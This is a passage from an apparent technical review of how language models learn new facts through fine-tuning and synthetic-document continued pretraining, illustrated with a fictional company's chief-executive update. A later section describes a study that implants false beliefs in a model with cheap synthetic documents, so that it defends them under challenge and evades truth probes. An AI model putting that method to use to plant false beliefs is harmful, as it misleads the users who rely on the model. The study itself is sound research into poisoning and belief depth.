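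Many matrices fit the same training data, and the two designs lead training towards different ones. A simplified example shows why. Let the columns stand for Alice and Raul, and the rows for living in France and coding in Java:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&x\end{pmatrix}.$$

The training data requires the three entries of 1 but gives no information about $x$, which represents whether Raul codes in Java.

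Training a merged matrix favours a small Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here the norm is $\sqrt{3+x^2}$, which is smallest when $x=0$, so the model learns nothing about Raul's programming. Training separate matrices favours a small nuclear norm, which tends to be lower when the columns repeat the same pattern. It is about 2.24 when $x=0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 when $x=1$, where Raul's column is the same as Alice's, including the entry for Java.

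In the full theory, the expected answer leads every rival by at least

$$\min\left(\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{both}}}{m_{\text{one}}}},\,1\right),$$

where $m_{\text{both}}$ is the number of people in a group who appear with both properties and $m_{\text{one}}$ the number who appear with only the first. For 4 and 16 people, the lead is at least 0.5, compared with at least 1 for facts in the training data. The lead is positive even if only one person appears with both properties, which may explain why so few examples are enough.

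The theory predicts that the expected answer will always rank first, but the larger models often ranked another answer above it. This is not surprising, since the proof covers a single simplified attention layer and leaves out everything a model learned in pretraining. Merging the matrices would not be a good remedy because, by the same reasoning, it would also stop the small model from inferring that Raul speaks French.

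In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that the order of training also matters. They taught Qwen3 8B facts such as that chairs and sofas are both used for resting and that a sofa is furniture, then tested whether it classified a chair as furniture. It made such inferences 84% of the time when it learned all the facts together, 75% when it learned the shared use first, and 34% when it learned the fact that established the similarity last. They attribute this to shared properties bringing the model's internal vectors for two things closer together, so that what it later learns about one carries over to the other. An operator might use the order of training to limit false inferences, but this would also limit true ones.

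### How one surprising text spreads

A model can form a false association from a single text it sees several times, rather than from several examples with matching properties, as Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) found in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They call the effect priming, after the psychological term for the way one experience influences the response to the next.

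The Outlandish dataset, created with Gemini 1.5 Pro, contains 1,320 short texts. Each text includes one of 12 keywords, which are colours, places, jobs or foods. The 110 texts for each keyword range from true statements through invented stories and falsehoods to randomly shuffled words. One text about hurricanes ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion.

The researchers trained a model on one text at a time, adding each text to 20 or 40 consecutive small batches of ordinary training data. They then gave the model unrelated prompts of the same type, such as "The color of sand typically is". After training on the hurricane text, the model described sand, human skin and polluted water as vermilion.

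The priming score is the average, over these prompts, of

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword}\mid\text{prompt})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword}\mid\text{prompt})}.$$

A score of 1 means no average change. The memorisation score is the same ratio for the original text, and measures how much more likely the model has become to complete that text with the keyword. A high priming score can make the practical harm seem greater than it is. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, the score is 100, but the model will still almost never produce it. However, when the researchers sampled the model's responses, the keyword did appear more often.

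The probability that the model gave the keyword at its place in the text predicted priming better than seven other measurements an operator could make before training, including the text's length and how easy it is to read. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 usually caused priming, while more predictable ones caused very little. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It also held among texts with the same keyword, which share the same test prompts, so it cannot simply be due to some words being rarer than others.

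The pattern appeared after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 training steps apart. There was much less priming on prompts of a different type, such as questions about jobs after a text about a colour. The relationship between surprise and priming was much weaker when the text was placed in the model's context instead of being used for training.

Sun and colleagues do not know what causes priming. It may happen because surprising texts require larger changes to the model. Raising a keyword's probability from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 1 is a much bigger change than raising it from 1 in 10. As this explanation predicts, priming rose with memorisation during the first five training steps in PaLM 2, but it did not in Gemma or Llama.

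*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, an earlier study based on Outlandish, found that facts that conflict with common knowledge stay in a model for tens of thousands of training steps. Routine training on other text is therefore unlikely to remove them quickly.

### Two ways to reduce priming

The first remedy, which Sun and colleagues call the stepping-stone method, is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising when it appears. For example, one Outlandish text states that ripe bananas are vermilion. The rewritten version first describes them as a bright red-orange instead of their usual yellow, then calls the colour vermilion. This keeps the claim the same but spreads the surprise over several words.

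The researchers applied stepping stones to the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming. Ordinary rewrites and texts describing the consequences of the claim reduced priming less, so rewording alone cannot explain the extra benefit of stepping stones.

For the second remedy, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps, then undid the largest 8% of the weight changes. They found this remedy by accident. Keeping only the largest 15% of changes preserved both memorisation and priming, but keeping a band of smaller changes instead reduced priming. Removing the largest 4% had only a mild effect.

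| Remedy | Fall in priming, PaLM 2 | Fall in priming, Gemma 2B | Fall in priming, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping-stone rewriting | 75% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Removing the largest 8% of changes | 96% | about 70% | about 50% |

Both remedies left memorisation largely intact, and removing the largest changes did not make PaLM 2 worse at predicting Wikipedia text. But the remedies do not always eliminate the leak. If a text has a priming score of 100, a 96% reduction leaves a score of 4, so the keyword is still four times as likely as before training.

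Memorisation is also a limited test of learning. It shows that the model can complete the original sentence, but Tarnwick's operator needs the model to answer customers who phrase the question in their own words.

Stepping stones may be hard to use for names. A description such as "bright red-orange" makes "vermilion" easier to predict, but no description of a new chief executive would lead a model to predict "Ilse Marrant". Mentioning the name earlier would only move the surprise to that mention. Removing the largest weight changes does not depend on the wording, so it may work better for new names, although Sun and colleagues did not test it on them.

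### Can a model keep the useful inferences?

In both accounts, a model extends a new association to similar cases after very little training. In the experiments on out-of-context reasoning, the similar cases are people who share a property, such as where they live, while in priming they are prompts that call for the same type of answer, such as a colour. Huang's theory does not explain why surprising keywords spread further, and Sun's measurements do not separate valid inferences from false ones. The two effects may have a common cause, but neither study shows that they do.

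Removing false inferences while keeping true ones is hard because the new sentences alone may not be enough to tell them apart. "Alice speaks French" and "Alice codes in Java" have the same form. The distinction depends on what the model has already learned about countries, languages and programming.

In *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, Peng, An and colleagues (2025) examined how a model links cities to countries before fine-tuning. They fitted a linear map that predicts the model's scores for the country where someone lives from its scores for the city. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on new facts about which cities people lived in. The model inferred the correct country in 53.7% of cases, usually when the map had a strong link between the city and its country. For Indianapolis, the link to India (0.15) was stronger than the link to the United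 States (−0.05), and the model placed new residents of Indianapolis in India.

This check can warn an operator about some false inferences, but it misses others. The map correctly linked Helsinki to Finland, but the model answered Sweden, which had a higher probability in general. The model can also fail to make useful inferences. After learning facts about chief executives, it inferred the matching company only 4.3% of the time.

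Tarnwick's operator could also break the accidental pattern in the data by adding true statements about Leeds executives who are engineers or lawyers, so that working in Leeds no longer predicts being an accountant. This follows from Huang's explanation, but the researchers leave prevention to future work. Sun's remedies reduce leakage, but the tests did not measure whether the model could still draw valid conclusions from the new text.

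Leaked answers may also be hard to notice. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that models gave more confident and consistent answers when the things named in the question and answer often occurred together, even when those answers were wrong. For the strongest associations, most methods of detecting hallucinations did barely better than chance. Tarnwick's operator therefore cannot rely on low confidence to reveal a leak. The operator should ask the model directly about other companies' chief executives and about details of Marrant's career that the update left out.

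## Does continued pretraining teach facts more safely?

Much of the damage described so far came from training on short questions and answers. Continued pretraining uses running text instead, so it does not directly train a model to answer questions it has no basis for answering. Researchers have found ways to teach a model far more facts with continued pretraining, but they have mostly measured accuracy. There is little evidence that the method makes a model less likely to confabulate, and training on running text can also make a model lose old facts.

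The training objective is the one used in the original pretraining. For a document of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability that the model gives it after reading the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same formula but usually counts only the tokens of the answer. In continued pretraining every token counts, and most of them have little to do with the new fact. A press release about Tarnwick might contain the name "Ilse Marrant" three times in 400 words.

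### Why rereading a document teaches so little

The simplest approach is to train on the new documents several times. Yang, Band and colleagues tried this in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) with 265 articles and short books (1.3 million tokens). After four passes through these texts, Llama 3 8B answered fewer questions about them correctly than it had before. The researchers suggest that training on so much narrow text may have harmed the model's general command of English, and that the documents state each fact in too few ways.

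Allen-Zhu and Li tested the effect of varied wording in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work, and trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of them. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the training data.

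| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the second half (%) |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41 |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6 |

When trained on one biography per person, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but could rarely answer a question about it. More repetition did not help; a model with 682 million parameters still failed after 1,350 passes.

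To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each attribute from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the whole preceding passage, including the birth date and university, so a question that gave only the person's name didn't provide enough information. When the model had trained on five biographies per person, with varied wording and shuffled sentences, the classifier could read almost every attribute straight after the name.

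These models were trained only on biographies, so the results are more extreme than an operator should expect. Varying the biographies of only some people also improved answers about the others, and a large pretrained model has already seen many people described in many ways. Such a model does learn something from repeated training on the same text. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) found that this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on obscure facts from 7.4% to 15.9%.

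### EntiGraph

Yang and colleagues developed EntiGraph to turn a small collection of documents into a large and varied one. It works in three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo in the main experiment, reads a document and lists its entities, which can be people, places, objects or ideas.
2. The same model takes two or three of these entities at a time and writes a text about how they are related in the document.
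3. The researchers continue pretraining the target model on all these texts, with some general text mixed in as replay.

The second step produces variety because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of entities. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. The announcement about Tarnwick might have five entities (the company, Marrant, Pell, the post and the date), which give ten pairs and ten groups of three. The text about Marrant and Pell would have to explain that one succeeded the other.

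The researchers expanded the 1.3 million tokens to 455 million and trained Llama 3 8B on them twice. They then asked it 4,609 four-choice questions without showing it the documents. Accuracy rose from 39.49% before the training to 56.22% after it. GPT-4 scored 51.30%, also without the documents, and 86.09% when it could read the relevant article. Repeatedly paraphrasing the documents helped less, and the gains shrank so quickly that the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens.

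With EntiGraph, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of text, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which knowledge consists of links between pairs of entities. If the source links A to B and B to C, a text about A and C adds the missing link. After $t$ texts, the share of all pairs that the model knows is approximately

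$$p+C\left(1-\sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right).$$

Here $p$ is the share of pairs that the source links directly, and $C$ controls how many more the texts can add through chains of links. The pairs fall into groups, where $\mu(k)$ is the proportion in group $k$ and $a_k$ is the chance that one more text covers a given pair in that group. For example, 100 texts will cover 63% of the pairs whose chance is 1 in 100, but only about 10% of those whose chance is 1 in 1,000. Progress therefore slows as the easier pairs are covered and the harder ones remain.

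The formula also has a ceiling of $p+C$, because rewriting cannot add facts that do not follow from the source. The experiment's results had not plateaued at 455 million tokens. In the simplified model, the generated texts contain no mistakes and the target model retains everything in them.

### Active Reading

EntiGraph always prompts a model to describe how entities are related, whatever the document. In Active Reading, a method from Lin and colleagues, the model reads a document and proposes its own ways to study it, such as drawing up a timeline, inventing analogies or testing itself with questions. It then applies each strategy to the document to produce training text. In one version, the researchers also tell the model what kind of test to prepare for, such as a trivia competition.

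They compared the methods on SimpleWikiQA, which contains the 3,449 SimpleQA questions with a Wikipedia source, and on questions about companies' financial reports. Each rewriting method produced about 4 billion words.

| Training text for Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleWikiQA (% correct) | Financial reports (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
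| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Active Reading, told the kind of test | 66.3 | 61.5 |

On SimpleWikiQA, the best result matched the 65.9% that the original model scored when it could read the right document. On the financial questions, reading the document still worked much better, at 84.7%.

Active Reading's texts were less repetitive than those from the other methods, and the researchers think this is why it worked better. Coverage of the answers does not explain the difference, because when the researchers checked 100 SimpleWikiQA questions, every method's texts covered most of the answers and the question-and-answer text covered the most. Using a larger model to write the texts did not help either. The 8B model scored 66.3% after training on its own texts, but 62.3% after training on texts from a 70B model.

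### Seven fixed prompts

*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such elaborate methods are necessary. Its method, Scaling Prompt-engineered Augmentation, uses the same seven prompts for every document. The prompts ask a language model to explain the key concepts, draw a mind map, work out implications, write probing questions with answers, write a case study, write a discussion between two readers, and explain the text as a teacher would. Each prompt produces the same amount of text.

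They compared it with several methods, including SEAL (unrelated to SEAT), which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the texts. The table shows accuracy on 974 questions about 200 short Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset, and on the questions that Yang and colleagues used.

| Training text | Wikipedia passages, 120 million tokens (% correct) | Articles and books, 455 million tokens (% correct) |
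|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.3 | 39.3 |
| Paraphrases | 86.9 | – |
| Questions and answers | 89.6 | 52.3 |
| SEAL | 74.2 | – |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.2 |
| Active Reading | 90.3 | 51.8 |
| SPA | 91.3 | 57.0 |

SPA's lead over the next-best method is small, about ten questions on the Wikipedia passages. On the articles and books, the EntiGraph figure comes from the original paper, which used a different model to write the texts. The results show that seven fixed prompts can match the more elaborate methods, but not that they are clearly better.

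Tang and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the strategies that a model proposes for itself vary in quality. For five documents, they trained a separate model on the output of each strategy. Many of Active Reading's strategies brought little or no improvement, and SPA's prompts did better on average for every document. Second, reinforcement learning made SEAL's texts repetitive. SEAL was ahead when each method wrote only a few texts per passage, but it soon stopped improving. Repetitive text compresses more, and SEAL's texts compressed by a factor of 19, compared with about 4 for SPA and Active Reading.

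Using the prompts together seems to matter more than any one of them. With 22 million tokens, the single prompts scored between 79.0% and 85.5% on the Wikipedia passages, and all seven together scored 87.7%. It is less clear which prompts to include. Removing them one by one made accuracy rise and fall by a few points, and a selection that worked slightly better on the Wikipedia passages worked slightly worse on the articles and books.

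### Objective, variety or amount of text?

The training objective cannot explain the differences between these methods, because they all use next-token training. In the EntiGraph study, Yang and colleagues call the comparison that uses question-and-answer text "QA SFT", after supervised fine-tuning, but they train on that text with the same continued pretraining procedure they use for the rest.

Two of SPA's comparisons help to separate variety from amount. Both used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to write about the articles and books.

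| Training text | 27 million tokens (% correct) | 455 million tokens (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| SPA's seven prompts | 52.3 | 57.0 |

On this test, using 17 times as much text added just under 5 points in each case, and switching from one kind of text to seven added about the same.

Yang found that EntiGraph's synthetic texts and paraphrases shared similar proportions of short word sequences with their sources. For sequences of four tokens, the proportions were 3.7% for EntiGraph and 3.0% for paraphrases. EntiGraph's advantage may therefore come from bringing together facts that the source states far apart, rather than from more varied wording.

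Question-and-answer text is still efficient when the amount of text is small. At about 28 million tokens, it outperformed EntiGraph, which needed much more text to reach a similar accuracy. But those 28 million tokens cost over $5,000 to produce, because GPT-4 Turbo had to process a long article to write each batch of short questions.

None of these studies tests whether next-token training is safer than supervised fine-tuning. A fair test would train on the same text both ways, computing the loss on all tokens in one case and only on the answers in the other, and compare the damage to old facts. Other evidence suggests that running text offers no special protection. Zucchet and colleagues saw old knowledge collapse while training their model on biographies rather than questions.

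A better argument for teaching facts through running text first and the question format afterwards is that fine-tuning on known facts does little damage. If Tarnwick's model has already learned about Marrant from varied documents, a later training question about the chief executive uses a known fact. This makes the second stage safer, but the first stage can still damage old facts.

### Does the model make fewer things up?

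The EntiGraph study provides the most direct evidence. Yang and colleagues trained their models to follow instructions and asked them to summarise each article or book from its title and author alone. GPT-4 then split each summary into claims, checked them against the original, and counted the false claims and the true ones that mattered to the main message.

When the researchers asked for longer summaries, the model trained on the original documents made many more false claims and hardly any more relevant true ones. The EntiGraph model added relevant true claims with only a small increase in false ones, and its rate of false claims was similar to those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a smaller comparison, training on EntiGraph text cut to 29 million tokens also led to fewer false claims than training on paraphrases, so the improvement does not come only from more text.

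One example shows both the improvement and its limits. "Beach Scene" is a story about Purnie, an animal who can stop time and dies after using this power to save a group of people. The model trained on the original documents described a painting of people enjoying a day by the sea. The EntiGraph model's summary included Purnie and the power to stop time, but described Purnie as a young boy who has to save himself and the animals from greedy explorers. This summary is closer to the story, but a reader would find its mistakes harder to spot.

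The researchers asked for summaries only of documents that the model had trained on, so the results do not show whether it would invent a plot for a story that does not exist. The multiple-choice test could not detect abstention. Its four options did not include "I don't know", and because the models sometimes failed to answer in the right form, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each question and discarded those without a valid choice, which would have included any that declined to choose.

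The other studies report only accuracy. Lin and colleagues tested WikiExpert, the model they trained on the most text, on SimpleQA, where the share of correct answers rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. They do not separate wrong answers from abstentions. If each wrong answer loses a point, WikiExpert's score could be anywhere from 23.5, if it abstained whenever it was not right, to −53.0, if it never abstained. Allen-Zhu and Li counted exact matches, and Tang and colleagues counted correct answers. None of the four studies measures calibration or tests the model on related facts that the documents leave out.

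In one example involving related facts, Lin and colleagues asked a partly trained model who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. It named Geoffrey Hinton, whom the document mentions as the winner in another year. They note that such models still gave well-formed and reasonable answers when they were wrong. A model trained on varied texts about Tarnwick could make the same kind of mistake and name Marrant as the head of the non-existent Lisbon office.

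### Errors in the synthetic text

The model that writes the training text can make mistakes, which the target model then learns as facts. The same mechanism lets researchers implant false beliefs on purpose. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis that extends the EntiGraph work, reports a check of 150 sentences from the synthetic texts. The researchers judged 53% subjective, such as interpretations of a story. The source supported 94.4% of the rest (95% confidence interval 88.9–98.6%).

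That is a low error rate, but it applies to a lot of text. If a sentence averages 25 tokens, 455 million tokens contain about 18 million sentences, of which about 8.5 million make factual claims. At an error rate of 5.6%, nearly half a million of those claims would be unsupported. Scattered errors may do little harm, because the texts also state the correct facts many times. An error that the writing model makes consistently would be more serious, because the target model would be trained on it in many different wordings, which makes a fact easy to learn.

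Yang warns that errors may be more common with harder material, such as research papers. The writing model may also get recent changes wrong. If its training data ends before September 2026, it may name Owen Pell from memory when it writes about Tarnwick's management. SPA prompts the model to keep strictly to the source, which should help, but Tarnwick's operator should still search the texts for Pell's name and check every sentence that contains it. Subjective sentences need checking too, because a remark that the appointment signals a change of strategy could later reach a customer as fact.

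The method can still work with a weaker writing model. Yang also used Llama 3.1 8B to write 334 million tokens. The model trained on this text was less accurate than the one trained on GPT-4 Turbo's text, but as the amount of text grew, both improved at the same rate. This also suggests that the benefit comes from the varied text rather than from knowledge passed on by a stronger model.

### How much old text to replay

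Yang and colleagues used general web text for about 10% of the training batches. Lin and colleagues also began with 10%, but found that the web text was not strictly necessary when training on a small set of documents, and that leaving it out raised accuracy on SimpleWikiQA by a couple of points.

The researchers needed much more general text when they added other Wikipedia articles. With 4 or 16 times as many documents, the model recalled far fewer of the original facts. Making each training step 30 times larger helped the model learn but damaged its existing abilities, so the researchers also increased the share of general text from 10% to almost 50%. Performance on older questions and recall of the new facts both recovered, although the number of steps spent on the original documents stayed the same.

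The higher share of general text may not have caused the recovery. The run with the most general text was also 32 times as long as the run with the least, and almost half of it was texts about other Wikipedia articles. Lin and colleagues do not know why general text would help a model learn new facts.

Replay did not prevent all the losses either. The researchers trained WikiExpert on equal amounts of general text and synthetic text about the whole of Wikipedia, 8 trillion tokens in all. Compared with Llama 3.1 8B, its score fell from 54.4 to 48.6 on a test of school mathematics and from 48.0 to 39.4 on a test of programming. Its scores rose on two general-knowledge tests, but Wikipedia covers much of the material in those tests, so correct answers learned from the new training could hide the loss of older knowledge.

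Tarnwick's operator also has to consider what the replayed text contains. Older web pages may name Pell as chief executive and so counteract the update. General web text also probably contains few examples of someone declining to answer a question. Unlike the unanswerable questions that Shen and colleagues replayed, it may therefore preserve the model's old facts without preserving its tendency to abstain.

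### Restoring the assistant

These studies mostly started from base models, which have had no post-training, but an operator usually has a finished assistant. One option is to return to the base model, add the new facts, and repeat the instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues did this, using 250 million tokens of conversations for the tuning. It raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 in a standard comparison from zero to 6.25%, about the same as an older Llama chat model's. The tuned model could still use the new facts in its summaries.

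The other option is to continue pretraining the assistant itself, which avoids repeating the later stages but may weaken what the model learned in them, including when to abstain. None of these studies tests whether the model still abstains after either option.

One advantage of repeating the instruction tuning is that the operator can add the new facts first and then apply Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite with the updated base model. The claim about Marrant should then pass instead of being deleted as unknown. The same check would also catch old facts that the model lost during the update, so the instruction data wouldn't train it to state facts it can no longer recall.

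## Does the model use a new fact consistently or only repeat it?

An updated model that answers "Ilse Marrant" when a customer asks who runs Tarnwick Instruments may have learned little more than that answer. It might fail to name Tarnwick when asked which company Marrant runs, or address an invitation for Tarnwick's chief executive to Owen Pell instead of Marrant. A test that only rephrases the training question would miss both faults, so good recall is weak evidence that a model has learned a fact.

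### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described the best-known fault of this kind in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. Some facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always put the description first. A third group appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed.

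| Order in training | Questions in the same order (% correct) | Questions in the reverse order (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When the training facts put the name before the description, and the question gave the description and asked for the name, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random one. GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The GPT-4 result is less direct evidence, because the researchers could not see its training data and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid giving out personal information.

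The training objective explains much of this. Next-token training on "The chief executive of Tarnwick is Ilse Marrant" teaches the model to predict Marrant from Tarnwick, but not the reverse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this by hiding words in the training text and training models to fill them in, so that either half of a fact could be missing. Gemma 3 4B correctly answered 45.0% of reversed questions about invented celebrities, and BERT-Large, an older model designed to fill gaps, answered 86.4%. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers never hid the half that the reversed question asks for.

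Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once in the normal order and once with the words reversed but the names intact. They report far better results on reversal tasks. Tarnwick's operator could more simply make sure the training documents mention Marrant before Tarnwick about as often as after it.

Even a model that answers in both directions may have learned two separate facts. Coda-Forno and his co-authors compared the internal vectors for a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. A simple classifier could not reliably tell such pairs from certain pairs of different facts, although it could have missed a more complicated link. If the two directions are separate, a later update could change one and leave the other. Once Marrant leaves, the model might name the successor when asked who runs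 Tarnwick, but still say that Marrant runs it when asked about Marrant.

### Is the reversed fact missing or hard to reach?

Models can usually reverse a fact that is in their context. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* compares in-context learning with fine-tuning on Berglund's celebrities, using Gemini 1.5 Flash. With all the training sentences in its context, the model nearly always chose the right name out of four for a reversed description. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it was almost never right, although guessing would be right 25% of the time. It favoured the names it had been trained to produce, regardless of the description.

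In the same experiments, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals on a set of 110 invented categories with connected properties, which qualifies the original finding. The researchers suggest that related facts give a model another way to infer the reverse. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may be more likely to infer that eagles are birds if it has also learned that eagles have wings. An announcement that states only Marrant's appointment would not supply such related facts.

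Adding inferences to the training data helped more. The researchers had a model read the data in context and write out reversals and other consequences, then fine-tuned on these as well. This often matched or beat learning from context, but it worked less well for categories with only one fact in the training data. The researchers tested mainly one model, mostly on nonsense words.

Larger models have the same trouble with facts from pretraining. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer two direct and two reversed questions without that passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning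 first.

Models found reversed questions harder than direct ones, except in multiple-choice form. Calderon and his co-authors conclude that the reversed fact is present but hard to recall. But a multiple-choice question supplies the name, so a model that has learned only that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club could pick Oasis by checking each band in turn. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not directly know. This may work partly because the model proposes candidates and then checks them in the same way.

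### Implanting false facts on purpose

Reversal is only one test of whether a model has absorbed a fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured what they call belief depth, or whether a model applies a fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does true statements. They implanted 24 false facts, spanning four levels of plausibility, in Llama 3.3 70B one at a time.

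| Level | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports in the training data |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
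| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers wrote several paragraphs of background for each fact and compared prompting, a knowledge-editing method called AlphaEdit, and further training on synthetic documents. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of standing instructions, and the researchers used the most effective one. AlphaEdit links one subject to one new object at a time, so they split the background into single-sentence claims.

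To produce the documents, a language model listed types of text, such as news articles and textbooks, proposed ideas for each type, wrote drafts, and then criticised and revised them. This gave 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens per fact, and cost about $80. The researchers then trained the finished assistant on these documents with LoRA and the next-token objective.

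Training on these documents alone made the model bring up the new fact where it did not belong. After learning a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval, one model mentioned Relyvrio to someone asking about careers in health policy. To limit this, the researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and began every synthetic document with a short marker that they left out of the loss.

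During training, the topic of the new fact always follows the marker, so the model can learn to raise the topic when the marker is present instead of everywhere. Because the loss excludes the marker, the model never learns to write it. In normal use the marker is absent, but the model can still use the fact when a question requires it. The final models still mentioned the new topic somewhat more often than the original model did.

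### Using the fact and defending it

One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model applied it, the researchers asked it for things like code for a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery kitchen, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, and the researchers discarded unclear answers. Models that had learned from prompts or synthetic documents generally used the false fact, except at the egregious level. Models edited with AlphaEdit generally did not.

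Recall is a poor test of whether a model uses a new fact consistently. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of the background text, keeping the total at 40,000. The model trained on paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as the one trained on varied documents, but applied the fact much less in the indirect tasks.

The researchers also pressured the models to give up the false fact. They warned each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave it up, but models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it, and some argued back with details from the documents.

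One of the false facts was that Kansas voters passed an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022, when they had rejected it. After the warning, the prompted model correctly reported the defeat, while the model trained on documents repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. More reasoning did not help much either. A reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of its reasoning.

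A search result with the true account substantially weakened the model's false belief. But a false search result swayed the original model about as much on most kinds of fact, so this mainly shows that models' answers follow the documents in their context.

### What the internal tests found

Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors to separate true from false answers to general-knowledge questions. When they applied it to the implanted facts, it usually labelled the false version true and the true version false, whether the facts were implanted with prompts or with synthetic documents. The egregious facts were again the exception.

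In a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained classifiers to find the false ones, always testing them on a topic left out of their training. The classifiers caught most of the false facts, but when the facts were implanted with synthetic documents, they missed every after-cutoff fact and three of the five before-cutoff ones.

The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. The classifiers may have picked up traces of that style, so detection does not prove that the model disbelieved a fact.

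### The same method works for true and false facts

Synthetic documents produced the most coherent beliefs of the three methods, although all 24 facts were false. An operator can therefore use a model's consistency to judge how well it has learned a fact, but not whether the fact is true.

Warning signs in the documents had little effect on what the models believed. The researchers began each document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. This reduced belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others. Attributing the claims to real institutions, invented ones or none also made no difference. A model that learned a wrong date for Marrant's appointment from its documents might therefore defend that date against a customer who had the right one.

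The model was inconsistent about implausible facts. After training on the inverse cube law, it used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The before-cutoff facts are better evidence for Tarnwick, because the model had to replace something it had learned, as it must replace Pell with Marrant. The after-cutoff facts are the hardest to interpret, although they seem the closest match to Marrant's appointment, which is plausible and happened after the model's cutoff. Many of them were claims that a surprising real event, such as the fall of the Assad regime, had not happened, which the original model already tended to assume. On open-ended questions about these facts, the original model also declined to answer about 50% of the time and the trained model about 20%, and the researchers scored only the answers they received.

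A true update should be no harder to implant than a plausible false one, since it fits better with everything else the model has learned. But it may require the model to distinguish between earlier and later dates, which these tests did not require. They only made the model choose between a true and a false version of the same event. Pell really did run Tarnwick until September 2026, so the model has to keep that answer for earlier dates.

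Cost is another difference. Generating 20 million tokens for each of 200 separate updates would take 4 billion tokens and cost about $16,000. The operator could probably use fewer documents, because belief in the more plausible facts was already high after 10,000.

### Facts the model has memorised but cannot use

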